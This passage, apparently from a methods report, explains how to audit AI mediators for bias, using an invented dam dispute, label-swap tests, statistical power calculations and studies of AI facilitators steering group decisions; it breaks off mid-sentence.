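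So a language model can do most of the splitting and matching, with people checking a sample from every group. The sample should be larger for small groups, because a random 5% of 100 submissions is only five, and quite possibly none of those would come from a group of ten. People should give the overall verdict, and they need a definition to work from. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) has a useful one. Its raters mark a summary as fair or as leaning positive or negative, according to the proportion of distinct positive and negative opinions it mentions, which is much more specific than asking whether it seems biased.

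### The Habermas Machine's fairness tests

A group statement is harder to check by counting claims, because it is supposed to combine views and may leave most of them out. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues instead measured how strongly the majority and the minority each influenced the Habermas Machine's statements.

They used an embedding, which turns each text into a list of 768 numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question, they embedded a sentence that agreed with a proposal and one that disagreed with it, and drew a line between the two. They then gave every opinion and group statement a position on that line. The positions were reasonably meaningful, since an opinion's position had a correlation of 0.64 with how strongly its author had said they agreed. Nearly all the group statements (96%) fell within the range of their own group's opinions.

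The next step was to work out the weights. In an invented group of five, three people are at 0.8 on the line and two are at 0.2. If everyone counts equally, the statement should be at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. If it is at 0.50, the minority had 50% of the weight, more than its 40% share of the group.

In the real groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, almost exactly in proportion to its size. Its weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, which were produced after participants wrote critiques. Tessler and colleagues think the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the objectors. Groups preferred the revised statements, so the extra weight doesn't seem to have reduced support much.

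This is good evidence that the machine doesn't simply side with the majority, but the measurement has only one dimension. In the dam example, the conservationists and the ten would both be near the "remove" end of the line. A statement that mentioned salmon instead of the sacred river would stay at about the same point, so the test wouldn't detect the substitution. The weights are also averages over many groups of up to five people, and don't show how the machine would treat ten people among 100.

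Like the participants, 155 raters from outside the groups found the machine's statements clearer than those by human mediators. They also thought the machine's statements captured the majority view better, but they saw no significant difference in whether the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

Tessler and colleagues also tested whether slanted statements had changed people's minds. Opinions did drift towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the cohort, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. If the machine had caused this by leaning towards the majority, groups that saw more majority-leaning statements should have moved further, but the researchers found no significant relationship. They also found no significant link between slant and opinion change in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, where opinions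 on several questions had shifted the same way in many groups.

The second estimate was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, so the data are consistent with values from about −0.03 to 0.25. That range includes both zero and a moderate effect in the direction people worry about, so a summary can accurately report that no link was found, but not that none exists.

### When the predicted ballots are wrong

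Counting the Habermas Machine's predicted rankings equally is fair only if the predictions are equally accurate for everyone. In the dam case, misreading the households' second choice changed the winner. Random errors that favour no particular option can also tilt the result if they are more common for some people than for others.

Suppose a model predicts which of two statements a person prefers and is right with probability *p*. On average, that person adds *p* votes to the statement they prefer and 1 − *p* to the other, a net contribution of 2*p* − 1. If the model is right 95% of the time about the farmers and 70% of the time about the ten, each farmer counts for 0.9 of a vote and each of the ten for 0.4. At 50% the model is guessing, and a person's preference has no effect on the expected margin.

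In the dam election, Fast beats Keep by 55 to 45. Suppose the model's predictions are right 95% of the time for everyone else but no better than chance for the ten. The 45 remaining supporters of Fast and the 45 farmers then cancel out, so the predicted result is on average a tie, even with no counting errors.

It isn't known how large these differences are for the Habermas Machine, but research on other reward models gives some reason for concern. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models fit the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that prompting them to take a group's view wasn't enough to fix this. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found significant differences between demographic groups in the average scores of every reward model it tested, although the best models tended to be fairer. Both studies tested general-purpose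 reward models, and a difference in average scores doesn't necessarily mean a difference in accuracy.

Tessler and colleagues built a reward model specifically for this task, and it outperformed a much larger general model. But they reported in 2026 that people over 65 were underrepresented in its training data, and they doubt that any model will ever predict preferences perfectly. They suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them, asking participants clarifying questions when their predicted preferences are uncertain, and using counting methods that allow for uncertainty instead of treating each prediction as a definite vote.

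Having the model write more candidate statements may not help. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) ran a version of the Habermas Machine built on a small open model and scored its statements by how badly they fit the person they served worst. The score, where lower is better, was 15.54 with one candidate, 15.55 with 50, and somewhat worse for the numbers in between.

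An auditor can measure the problem by asking people in each group to rank a few candidate statements and comparing their answers with the predictions. If each of the ten ranks five statements, the auditor can check 100 pairs, which should be enough to tell 70% accuracy from 95%. The organisers could also drop the predictions for the final choice and let all 100 residents rank the last few statements, which would take each person a few minutes.

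## Checking whether the result changes when the parties' labels are swapped

Counting claims can show that the ten get less coverage than the farmers, but not why. The two groups wrote different things in different words, so the mediator may have reacted to the arguments or to the people making them. A swap test separates these explanations. The auditor changes only the label identifying who made an argument, then compares the mediator's outputs.

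The way a prompt labels a text's author can greatly change how a model rates the text. In an example from *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), the model DeepSeek Reasoner gave a text an agreement score of 0.85 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to "a person", but 0 when the prompt attributed the same text to "a person from China".

### Making the label the only difference

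An auditor at the dam could take a farmer's letter about irrigation and run the mediator on it twice, once with the farmers' label and once with the conservationists'. Raters then say which of the two summaries treats the letter's argument better, or that they see no difference. Someone should mask the labels in the summaries first, because the raters' own sympathies could otherwise affect the result.

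The label might be a party, a gender, an organisation or a dialect. The auditor also has to remove details that hint at the old label, since a letter that mentions "my wheat" still sounds like a farmer's. Dialect is probably the hardest to swap because the auditor has to rewrite the whole text. The auditor should then ask speakers of both dialects whether the two versions mean the same thing.

Some labels should affect the mediator's output. A mediator can reasonably give more weight to a hydrologist's statement that the wells are safe than to the same statement from a farmer. The organisers should therefore list in advance the labels that must make no difference, and require the output to stay the same only when those labels are swapped.

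Testing a version with no label also helps. If the conservationists' version does better than the farmers', comparing both with the unlabelled version can suggest whether the mediator favours conservationists or disadvantages farmers. But a missing label can itself affect the result. CRA's *Beyond the binary* (2026) describes an audit of six language models on more than 133,000 insurance claim evaluations. Most of the disparities appeared where the claimant's gender was non-binary or not specified, so a test that compared only men and women would have missed them.

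### Four rotations or 24 permutations

With four parties, the auditor can put all four arguments into the mediator together and rotate the labels:

| Run | Irrigation argument | Salmon argument | Power-bill argument | Sacred-river argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Farmers | Conservationists | Households | The ten |
| 2 | Conservationists | Households | The ten | Farmers |
| 3 | Households | The ten | Farmers | Conservationists |
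| 4 | The ten | Farmers | Conservationists | Households |

The auditor pairs each label with each argument exactly once, then averages over the arguments to compare the labels fairly. The order of the submissions should stay the same throughout, or the auditor won't be able to separate its effect from that of the labels.

The rotations leave gaps. The irrigation argument carries the farmers' label only in run 1, where the salmon argument carries the conservationists' label, so the auditor can't see how the mediator would treat the farmers on irrigation if the ten made the salmon argument. Running all 24 permutations covers every such combination and puts each label on each argument six times. Twelve runs are enough to put any two labels on any two arguments once, if the auditor picks the permutations that can be reached from run 1 by swapping pairs of labels an even number of times. For a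 written summary, 24 runs take little effort. The rotations are more useful when people have to rate every output.

### Is 24 against 8 tilt?

Suppose the auditor tests 200 letters, each once with the farmers' label and once with the conservationists'. The raters see no difference in treatment in 168 pairs. The version with the conservationists' label gets better treatment in 24 pairs, and the one with the farmers' label does in 8.

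A sign test asks how surprising this split would be if the label made no difference. Each of the 32 pairs that differ would then be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Of the 4,294,967,296 possible sequences of 32 tosses, 15,033,173 have at least 24 heads. Doubling that number, because a lopsided result in the farmers' favour would have been just as surprising, gives

p = 2 × 15,033,173 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.007.

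So a split at least this uneven would turn up about seven times in a thousand by luck alone.

The 168 pairs without a difference play no part in that calculation, but they matter for the size of the tilt. The net tilt is (24 − 8) / 200 = 8 percentage points in favour of the conservationists' label. An auditor needs both figures, because the p-value depends heavily on the number of pairs:

| Pairs | Favour conservationists' label | Favour farmers' label | Net tilt | p |
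|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 2 | 8 points | 0.29 |
| 200 | 24 | 8 | 8 points | 0.007 |
| 20,000 | 1,100 | 900 | 1 point | Below 0.0001 |

The smallest test finds the same tilt as the middle one, but its result could easily be due to chance. The largest test leaves almost no doubt that the label matters, though a tilt of one point may be too small to worry about. With 200 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the net tilt runs from about 3 to 13 points. If the organisers had set a tolerance of 5 points, the auditor would have good evidence of an effect but couldn't say that the tilt exceeded 5 points.

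The calculation assumes 200 separate letters. Running 20 letters ten times each would also produce 200 pairs, but they would contain much less information, because one oddly worded letter could account for ten of them.

Some of the 32 differences may also be unrelated to the labels, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) asked four models for the same verdicts five times. On average, 90% to 99% of a model's answers matched its most common one. The auditor can measure this noise by including pairs with identical labels. Noise should favour each side about equally often, so it doesn't create a net tilt.

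A net tilt of zero can also hide label effects that cancel out. If 16 pairs favoured each label, the mediator might be helping farmers when they write about irrigation and hurting them when they write about salmon. The auditor should break the results down by subject before concluding that the label has no effect.

A low p-value is weaker evidence when many labels are tested. The four groups at the dam form six pairs, so comparing every pair takes six tests. If the labels had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. With 20 tests, it would be 64%. The Bonferroni correction, a simple way to account for this, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The dam result stays below 0.05 when corrected for six tests (0.007 × 6 = 0.042) but not for 20 (0.14). Sharma and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg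 correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results counted as significant.

These corrections don't change the 8 points. But an auditor who tests 20 labels and reports only the largest tilt will probably overstate it, because it is the largest partly by chance. The auditor can fix this by testing that label again on new letters.

### Harshness to men or protection of women?

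Two 2026 swap tests on gender and blame show why it matters whose label the auditor changes. In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) built GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 conflict scenarios in which the narrator has clearly behaved badly. In one, the narrator keeps bees with a partner, diverts the money meant for the bees' winter sugar, and asks whether their reaction was reasonable. Language models wrote the scenarios with placeholders for the people, and other models checked them for hints of gender. Each scenario then became two prompts, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman".

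Gemini 3 Pro scored the wording of answers from ten models. In conflicts between couples, the models put full blame on men about 23 percentage points more often than on women for the same conduct. GPT-5.4 put full blame on men 90.2% of the time and on women 67.9% of the time. The models also used about three more punitive words when the narrator was a man and showed more empathy when the narrator was a woman. In public disputes, such as taking credit for a colleague's work, the average gap in full blame was only about 6 points.

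The scoring seems sound. When Si and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the scorer instead, the gaps were in the same direction in 97.5% of comparisons. Three people who didn't know the narrators' gender also compared 200 pairs of answers, and the automatic scores matched their majority verdict 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the measure. But every scenario has an obvious wrongdoer and the dam dispute doesn't, so people in the valley can learn little from the size of the gap.

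In the scenarios about couples, the swap changes both partners' genders. The man has a girlfriend and the woman has a boyfriend, so the models may be harsh to men, protective of women, or both (Popular AI, 2026, *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?*). The public disputes leave the other person's gender unstated, so the smaller gap there comes from the narrator's gender alone.

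Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of the narrator's gender separately from that of the other person's. They took 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault, and had GPT-4o rewrite each post in all four gender combinations. Making the narrator a woman cut the odds that the narrator was blamed by 9% to 52%, depending on the model. Making the other person a woman multiplied those odds by 2.7 to 9.2. In one post, the narrator had refused to move near a partner's university because the degree seemed unlikely to justify the extra rent and debt. When the narrator was a man, all four models excused him if the partner was a boyfriend, but three blamed him if the partner was a girlfriend.

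Protection of women may therefore explain much of the gap that Si and colleagues found between couples. The two effects aren't perfectly comparable, because in a manual check of 50 rewritten posts, the narrator's intended gender was clear in 92% and the other person's in all of them. That could make the narrator's gender look slightly less important than it is, but hardly by enough to explain such a large difference.

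"Nine times the odds" sounds worse than the results in percentage points. The figure of 9.2 is for GPT-5 mini. Across all 45,065 of its comparisons, which pool swaps of the narrator and of the other person, 3,502 verdicts changed in a woman's favour and 1,326 changed against a woman, a net effect of 4.8 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues used only posts on which at least 70% of Reddit users had agreed, and in a clear case the odds can rise a lot without changing the verdict. Verdicts might well change more easily in closer disputes, which are the kind that reach mediators.

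Popular AI mentions another study, from November 2026, in which models assigned men only 0.16 points more fault than women on a scale from 0 to 7. People may not share this bias. *Moral judgments in online discourse are not biased by gender* (Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales) found no gender bias in people's judgments online. A mediator's operator can't assume a gap of any particular size and has to test the system in use.

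In the dam dispute, the auditor should change the label of the group affected separately from the label of the speaker. For example, the same conservationist could say "removal would ruin the farmers" in one version and "removal would ruin the households" in another. If the summary treats the harm as serious in one version and doubtful in the other, the mediator is favoring one group. A test that swapped only the speakers would have missed this.

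### The developers' own tests

AI companies run similar tests on political questions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Each pair requests the same kind of help for opposing sides, such as a persuasive essay for each. An AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges whether the two responses are similarly detailed, engaged and well supported. It also records how often each model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses to help.

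In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Scores have risen since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a score of 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and a drop in refusals from 5.1% to 2.1%. In October, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 a score of 99%, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026).

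The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, also tested Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 36 pairs of its own. A grader from outside Anthropic found the answers even-handed in 34 to 36 of them. That is encouraging, but even 36 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of even-handed answers of 90%.

These scores don't show which side the failures favoured. A score of 98.3% means that about 23 of the 1,350 pairs failed. A split of 12 favouring the left and 11 the right would show no sign of tilt, but if all 23 favoured the same side, a sign test would almost completely rule out chance. Developers could easily publish the split.

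The method isn't a pure swap test either, because the two prompts ask for different arguments, and one side may have better evidence on a given topic. The grader, GPT-5, is another weak point. It agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 92% of the time, more than the 85% agreement in a similar exercise with human graders, but the two models could both make the same mistake. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked. A mediator that wrote politely about the ten but left out their claims might pass too.

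OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions. Each of 100 topics has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying the user's slant;
- stating political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more than another;
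- refusing without good reason.

The scale runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias. Answers to neutral and mildly slanted questions showed little bias. Charged questions produced more, and charged liberal ones produced the most. These results suggest that an auditor could also test a mediator by rewriting a calm letter as an angry one and checking whether anger helps one group more than another.

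OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touch on politics, policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share is similar, the rate of bias among its political answers could be about 17 times higher, though still under 0.2%.

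People can also perceive slant in answers that an AI grader rates as having little. In a study reported by Harrison (2025), both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in language models' answers on contentious topics. The survey by Stray and colleagues had a similar result for GPT 5.4. An operator who quotes a developer's score should therefore also ask people from each party whether they perceive slant.

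### From one user to several parties

In both companies' main tests, one user sends one prompt and gets one answer. A mediator deals with all the parties at once, and they compete for space in a single text. A model could write equally good essays for the farmers and the ten when each asks separately, but give the ten only two words when both sides must fit into a 200-word text. It could also give way to whichever party keeps repeating itself over an hour of discussion, which a test with a single exchange can't detect.

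The scores are also specific to the settings tested. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation) and Fable 5.1, the general-access version, with the system prompt from its consumer app. A company that builds a mediator on the same model writes its own system prompt, and a phrase like "focus on practical solutions" might make the model much less even-handed. A test of liberal and conservative positions also does not cover a dispute in which farmers, conservationists, households and an Indigenous community want four different things.

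The auditor should therefore test the finished mediator by swapping the parties' labels with all the submissions in place. A good score for the underlying model should count only as a reason to choose that model.

### Favour towards a kind of reason

Suppose the auditor runs all 24 permutations and measures how many of each argument's claims the summaries include. These are the invented averages:

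| Argument | Farmers' label | Conservationists' label | Households' label | The ten's label | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigation | 76% | 80% | 75% | 73% | 76% |
| Salmon | 70% | 76% | 71% | 67% | 71% |
| Power bills | 74% | 78% | 73% | 71% | 74% |
| Sacred river | 18% | 26% | 21% | 19% | 21% |
| **Average** | 59.5% | 65% | 60% | 57.5% | |

The labels change the result by at most 7.5 points on average. But the sacred river gets about 21% whoever speaks for it, about 50 points less than anything else. Even if the developer removed every effect of the labels, the ten would still lose most of their case.

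The mediator may favour cost over sacredness, but the swap test can't establish this. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) warns that language models may take an overly Western perspective, and such a model might treat sacredness as mere sentiment whoever expressed it. The swap test checks the effect of a label by comparing an argument with an exact copy under another label. To check the effect of a kind of reason, the auditor would need a version of "the river is sacred" that appealed to cost but was otherwise identical, and no such sentence exists. "The river is worth two million dollars a year to us" is a different claim, and the ten would reject it. The low coverage might also have a cause other than bias, for example if the argument was shorter or harder to divide into claims.

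A partial remedy is to use different arguments that people on both sides consider equally strong. The auditor collects arguments from cost and from sacredness, all of similar length and with the same number of claims. A panel of farmers and a panel from an Indigenous community, both from other valleys, then rate how good a case each argument makes for someone who holds that value. Suppose the farmers give an argument from cost 3.9 out of 5 and the other panel gives it 3.4, while an argument from sacredness gets 3.8 and 3.5. The auditor can keep these two as a pair. With enough such pairs, the sign test works as before.

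If the mediator still prefers the arguments from cost, differences in quality are unlikely to explain it. A pass is less informative because matching excludes some arguments. An argument from sacredness that the Indigenous panel rates 4.7 and the farmers rate 2.1 will rarely have a match, although it may be the one that matters most to the ten. The arguments that remain are likely to be those that farmers already find easy to respect.

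The auditor can also swap the kinds of reasons the two sides give. In a fictional version of the dispute, the farmers might hold the reservoir sacred because they scatter their parents' ashes there, while the conservationists argue that removing the dam would save money. If the mediator still gives sacredness little space, its treatment probably depends on the kind of reason rather than the side it supports. If coverage of sacredness rises sharply, the auditor should suspect a bias against removal.

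Neither test can determine how much of the summary should be about the sacred river. To decide that, the auditor still needs the benchmark and the ten people's own judgment of whether the summary contains their argument.

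## Testing the mediator on live groups

Reruns and swap tests work on a written record, so they can't show what people would have decided if the mediator had behaved differently or been absent. That takes an experiment with live groups, in which the auditor gives many groups the same task, randomly assigns the mediator to some of them, and compares the results. The aim is to detect steering, which is when the mediator's presence or style changes what a group decides.

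### What a randomised test compares

Suppose 500 small groups, drawn from many valleys with similar dams, each divide a restoration fund between new canals, salmon habitat and the repair of a ceremonial site. Half of the groups have an AI chair. These are the invented averages:

| | Canals | Salmon habitat | Ceremonial site | Groups that agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chair | 50% | 30% | 20% | 80% |
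| AI chair | 54% | 32% | 14% | 80% |

The ceremonial site's share of the money fell by six percentage points, or almost a third. An auditor who looked only at agreement would miss this and conclude that the chair made no difference.

Drawing lots matters because groups that asked for a chair might differ from the rest, for example by being more divided. When lots decide which groups get a chair, the two halves differ at the start only by chance, and the auditor can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

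A mediator can steer a group without tilt, because a fact can be a good reason to change one's mind. An auditor who finds a shift in opinion therefore still has to find out what caused it.

### The charity study

Parisi and colleagues ran a test like this in November 2025 with 879 participants and $7,200 of real money. Groups of three divided a budget among three charities in each of three rounds, with different charities each time. In each round, participants privately wrote down how they would split the money, chatted for five minutes, and then privately wrote down a split again. The final splits determined how much each charity received. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the payout, which gave participants a reason to seek agreement.

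The first experiment had 204 people in 68 groups and compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. Each model had a one-sentence instruction to help the group explore its options and move towards consensus. The second experiment had 675 people in 225 groups and used only Gemini. Each group had one round with a facilitator that mostly recapped, one with a facilitator that mostly asked questions, and one with no facilitator, in random order.

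The main measure was how much closer the members' splits became during the discussion, on a scale from 0 to 100. Agreement rose by 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the facilitator that recapped and 26.4 with the one that asked questions. Neither result differed significantly from the result without a facilitator. There was little room for improvement, since more than half of the discussions without a facilitator ended at the top of the scale.

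The allocations the groups agreed on did change. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the recapping one (p < 0.001). Three charities shared each budget, so a loss of 5.5 points is about a sixth of the average share of 33. In the first experiment, Gemini seemed to raise the share of an animal welfare charity, but that experiment had no rounds without a facilitator, so the comparison relies on such rounds from the second experiment.

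Neither facilitator argued for a charity. The one that recapped had instructions not to suggest figures, evaluate ideas or take sides. Parisi and colleagues think it steered groups anyway by repeating outlying proposals, which gave those proposals extra weight. They saw larger shifts for the charities on which people's splits varied most, where a facilitator would have more outlying proposals to repeat.

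This explanation is plausible, but it comes from reading transcripts, and one result fits it poorly. If repetition was the cause, the recapping facilitator should have had the larger effect on the Global Fund for Women, but its effect was 1.7 points smaller. That gap may well be chance. A follow-up experiment could test the explanation by giving some groups a facilitator that recaps people's reasons but never repeats their figures.

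The facilitators didn't make participation more equal. Members sent a total of 15 messages per round without a facilitator and 14 with one. The variance in how many messages each member sent was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the recapping one and 2.14 with the questioning one, each with an uncertainty of about 0.2. Yet participants clearly preferred having a facilitator, and almost 200 of those who preferred one gave inclusivity as a reason.

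Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", which is a little strong. Participants also rated how heard they felt after each round, averaging 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind of facilitator. The feeling of inclusion therefore shows up only in the written explanations of people who had already chosen a facilitator as their favourite. A facilitator can also include someone without getting them to write more, for example by asking the others to respond to their point, which a message count wouldn't detect.

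### How strong is the evidence of steering?

Parisi and colleagues planned the consensus analysis in advance but describe the steering analysis as exploratory. Nine charities and two facilitators make 18 comparisons. A p-value of 0.001 remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for that many comparisons (0.001 × 18 = 0.018), so the number of charities isn't the main problem.

A more serious problem is that results from three people who have just spent five minutes agreeing on a split aren't independent. Each charity also came up in only one of a group's three rounds, so for the Global Fund for Women, the second experiment compared about 75 groups with each facilitator to about 75 with none. With samples of that size, a difference of 5.5 points reaches p = 0.001 only if the standard deviation of the groups' results is about 10 points or less. If the test treated all 225 people on each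 side as independent, the standard deviation could be as high as about 18 points.

Parisi and colleagues say they used Welch's t-test, but not whether they treated each person or each group as one observation. If they treated each person as one, the true p-value could be much higher. Anyone with the data could settle this by averaging the three splits in each group before running the test.

The study was also slightly smaller than planned. Its formula for the number of groups is

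G = (z₁ + z₂)² / d²,

where d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations, z₁ depends on the significance level, and z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. For the first experiment, (2.39 + 0.84)² / 0.35² gives 86 groups after rounding up. For the second, (2.24 + 0.84)² / 0.19² gives 264. The researchers recruited about enough people (258 and 796), but they had to drop a whole group whenever one member left, and only 68 and 225 groups finished. This lowered the power from the planned 80% to about 69% and 73%.

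That loss is modest, so the study is still decent evidence that these facilitators don't greatly increase consensus on this task. But the formula was for the consensus analysis, where each group provides its own comparison, and nobody calculated how many groups the steering analysis needed. The steering result is a good reason to run a larger test, but it doesn't establish that AI facilitators work against women's charities.

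### How many groups a new test needs

In a new test, the auditor should choose the outcome in advance, such as the ceremonial site's share of the fund. Suppose the groups' results have a standard deviation of 20 points and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 5 points at the 5% significance level. The number of groups needed with the mediator, and again without it, is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 5² ≈ 252.

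The 2 is there because both averages are uncertain. With three people in each group, the test needs 1,512 participants. Smaller shifts cost far more to detect, because halving the shift quadruples the number of groups:

| Shift to detect | Groups per arm | People in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 63 | 378 |
| 5 points | 252 | 1,512 |
| 2.5 points | 1,005 | 6,030 |

Testing the main demand of each of the four parties, with a Bonferroni correction, would require about 357 groups per arm to detect a 5-point effect. Recording opinions before the discussion can reduce the number of groups needed. If the groups' average starting positions correlate at 0.6 with their final results, adjusting for them removes 36% of the variance, and 161 groups per arm are enough to test a single outcome.

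All these figures are numbers of groups. An auditor who mistook 252 groups for 252 people would recruit only 84 groups per arm and would detect a 5-point shift slightly more than a third of the time.

A single consultation can't show whether the mediator steered the residents, because nobody knows what they would have decided without it. Splitting the valley's 100 residents into 20 groups of five and giving ten of them an AI chair would help a little, but with the same standard deviation, this test would reliably detect only shifts of about 25 points or more.

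Operators therefore have to pool results from many consultations. Each consultation should assign chairs at random among its own groups, so that differences between valleys aren't mistaken for the effect of the chair. The auditor can then combine the differences found within each consultation.

Pooling results from different disputes requires an outcome that means the same thing in each. A shift towards removing a dam can't be added to a shift towards building a road, so one option is to measure shifts towards whatever most members of a group already believed. *Consensus or Diversity?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot that used this kind of measure. Dutch master's students discussed climate policy with an AI facilitator that either looked for common ground or introduced missing perspectives. The facilitator that looked for common ground seemed to move groups further in the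 direction they already leaned. The pilot had only 16 students in four groups, so this is weak evidence, but the measure would work in almost any dispute.

As in a swap test, opposing effects can cancel out in an average, so the auditor should also check whether the shifts vary more between consultations than they would by chance.

### No mediator, a human mediator or informed opinion

The size of a shift depends on the baseline. Parisi and colleagues compared their facilitators with no facilitator, which makes sense for short meetings that nobody would pay a person to chair. But a discussion without a mediator isn't neutral, because confident people can dominate it.

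When a task has a right answer, the auditor can tell whether a shift was an improvement. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Each member saw only some of the candidates' ratings, and a different candidate looked best to each member, so the group had to pool what its members knew. In two thirds of the groups, a language model summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued against early agreement, either in the shared chat or in private messages. It didn't know the candidates' ratings. All three members chose the best candidate in 32.6% of the groups without a facilitator and 56.5% of those with one.

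This counts as steering, and most people would welcome it. Some of the gain may have come from more agreement rather than better judgement, because a group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and groups with a facilitator were unanimous far more often. As in the charity study, the facilitator didn't make members' contributions more equal. A similar test at the dam could show whether a chair helps residents pool what they know about wells and salmon, but not whether the chair gave the river's sacredness the right weight, because there is no answer key for that.

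Comparing the AI with a human mediator makes sense for an organiser who would otherwise hire one. Tessler and colleagues tested the drafting of group statements and report that participants endorsed the Habermas Machine's statements more than those written by human mediators. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* describes an experiment on live disputes, in which 164 people played an online seller arguing with a customer about a basketball jersey. The disputes ended without a deal 47% of the time with an AI mediator, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with no mediator, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

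The AI suggested trade-offs far more often, though, at 38% of its opportunities to speak compared with 7% for the humans. Suggesting a trade-off is reasonable in a quarrel about refunds and reviews, but the ten people at the dam might find it insulting. The human mediators were crowd workers with a page of instructions, and a language model played every customer, so the experiment doesn't show how AI compares with professionals in disputes between people.

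A test that compares an AI mediator with humans also needs many human mediators. With only two or three, the auditor could mistake one person's habits for a difference between humans and AI. Human mediators can also be biased, so an AI mediator that matches them is no worse than they are but may not be neutral.

The third baseline is informed opinion, meaning what people would think after learning about an issue and discussing it with others. Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, try to measure this. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question opposing experts, and then survey them again.

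In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) used four American deliberative polls to judge how chatbots influence opinions. They assigned each of 4,088 Americans one of six language models and one of 12 topics, which together covered 65 policy proposals. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. Among those who discussed their topic, average opinions tended to shift in the same direction as they had in the polls (p = 0.02 for questions about American politics and p = 0.01 for questions about AI chatbots). The travel group showed no such pattern. This supports the earlier argument against aiming for zero persuasion.

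But the chatbot conversations didn't measurably change the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican, which had shrunk by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale in the polls. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that chatbots may be more likely than political opponents to tell people what they want to hear. A mediator that did this could agree with each party at the dam in separate interviews and leave them further apart when the joint session began.

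Informed opinion also has limits as a baseline, because somebody has to choose the briefing materials and polls go out of date. One of the four polls was the 2021 climate event on Stanford's platform, where software moderated the groups, so the software may have influenced the opinions used as the baseline. The experiment covered conversations between one person and a chatbot, whereas a mediator deals with several parties.

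A valley that had held a deliberative poll about its dam would also have less need for an AI mediator. Poll results are more useful as a baseline for testing a mediator beforehand, on issues that polls have already covered. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls. They recommend investigating each large difference instead, and are especially concerned about differences that benefit the company that made the model.

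### Small slants that add up

A slant too small to notice in one message may matter if the mediator applies it to every message. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics. Although instructed to preserve the writer's meaning, the models shifted the opinions the posts expressed, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism.

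The models' stated opinions predicted these shifts poorly. The correlation between the two was 0.41, and on atheism the models expressed positive views but tended to make posts less favorable to it. So an auditor can't rely on a model's stated opinion about dams to predict how it will reword the farmers' case.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then built a mathematical model of how such a slant spreads. Each person has an opinion between 0 and 1. In every round, people update it by averaging their original opinion, with weight λ, and the opinions they hear from others, with weight 1 − λ. The AI system sits in between and moves each message a fraction 1 − m of the way towards a fixed point. If everyone has the same λ and the same total influence on others, the average opinion eventually shifts by the slant of a single edit multiplied by

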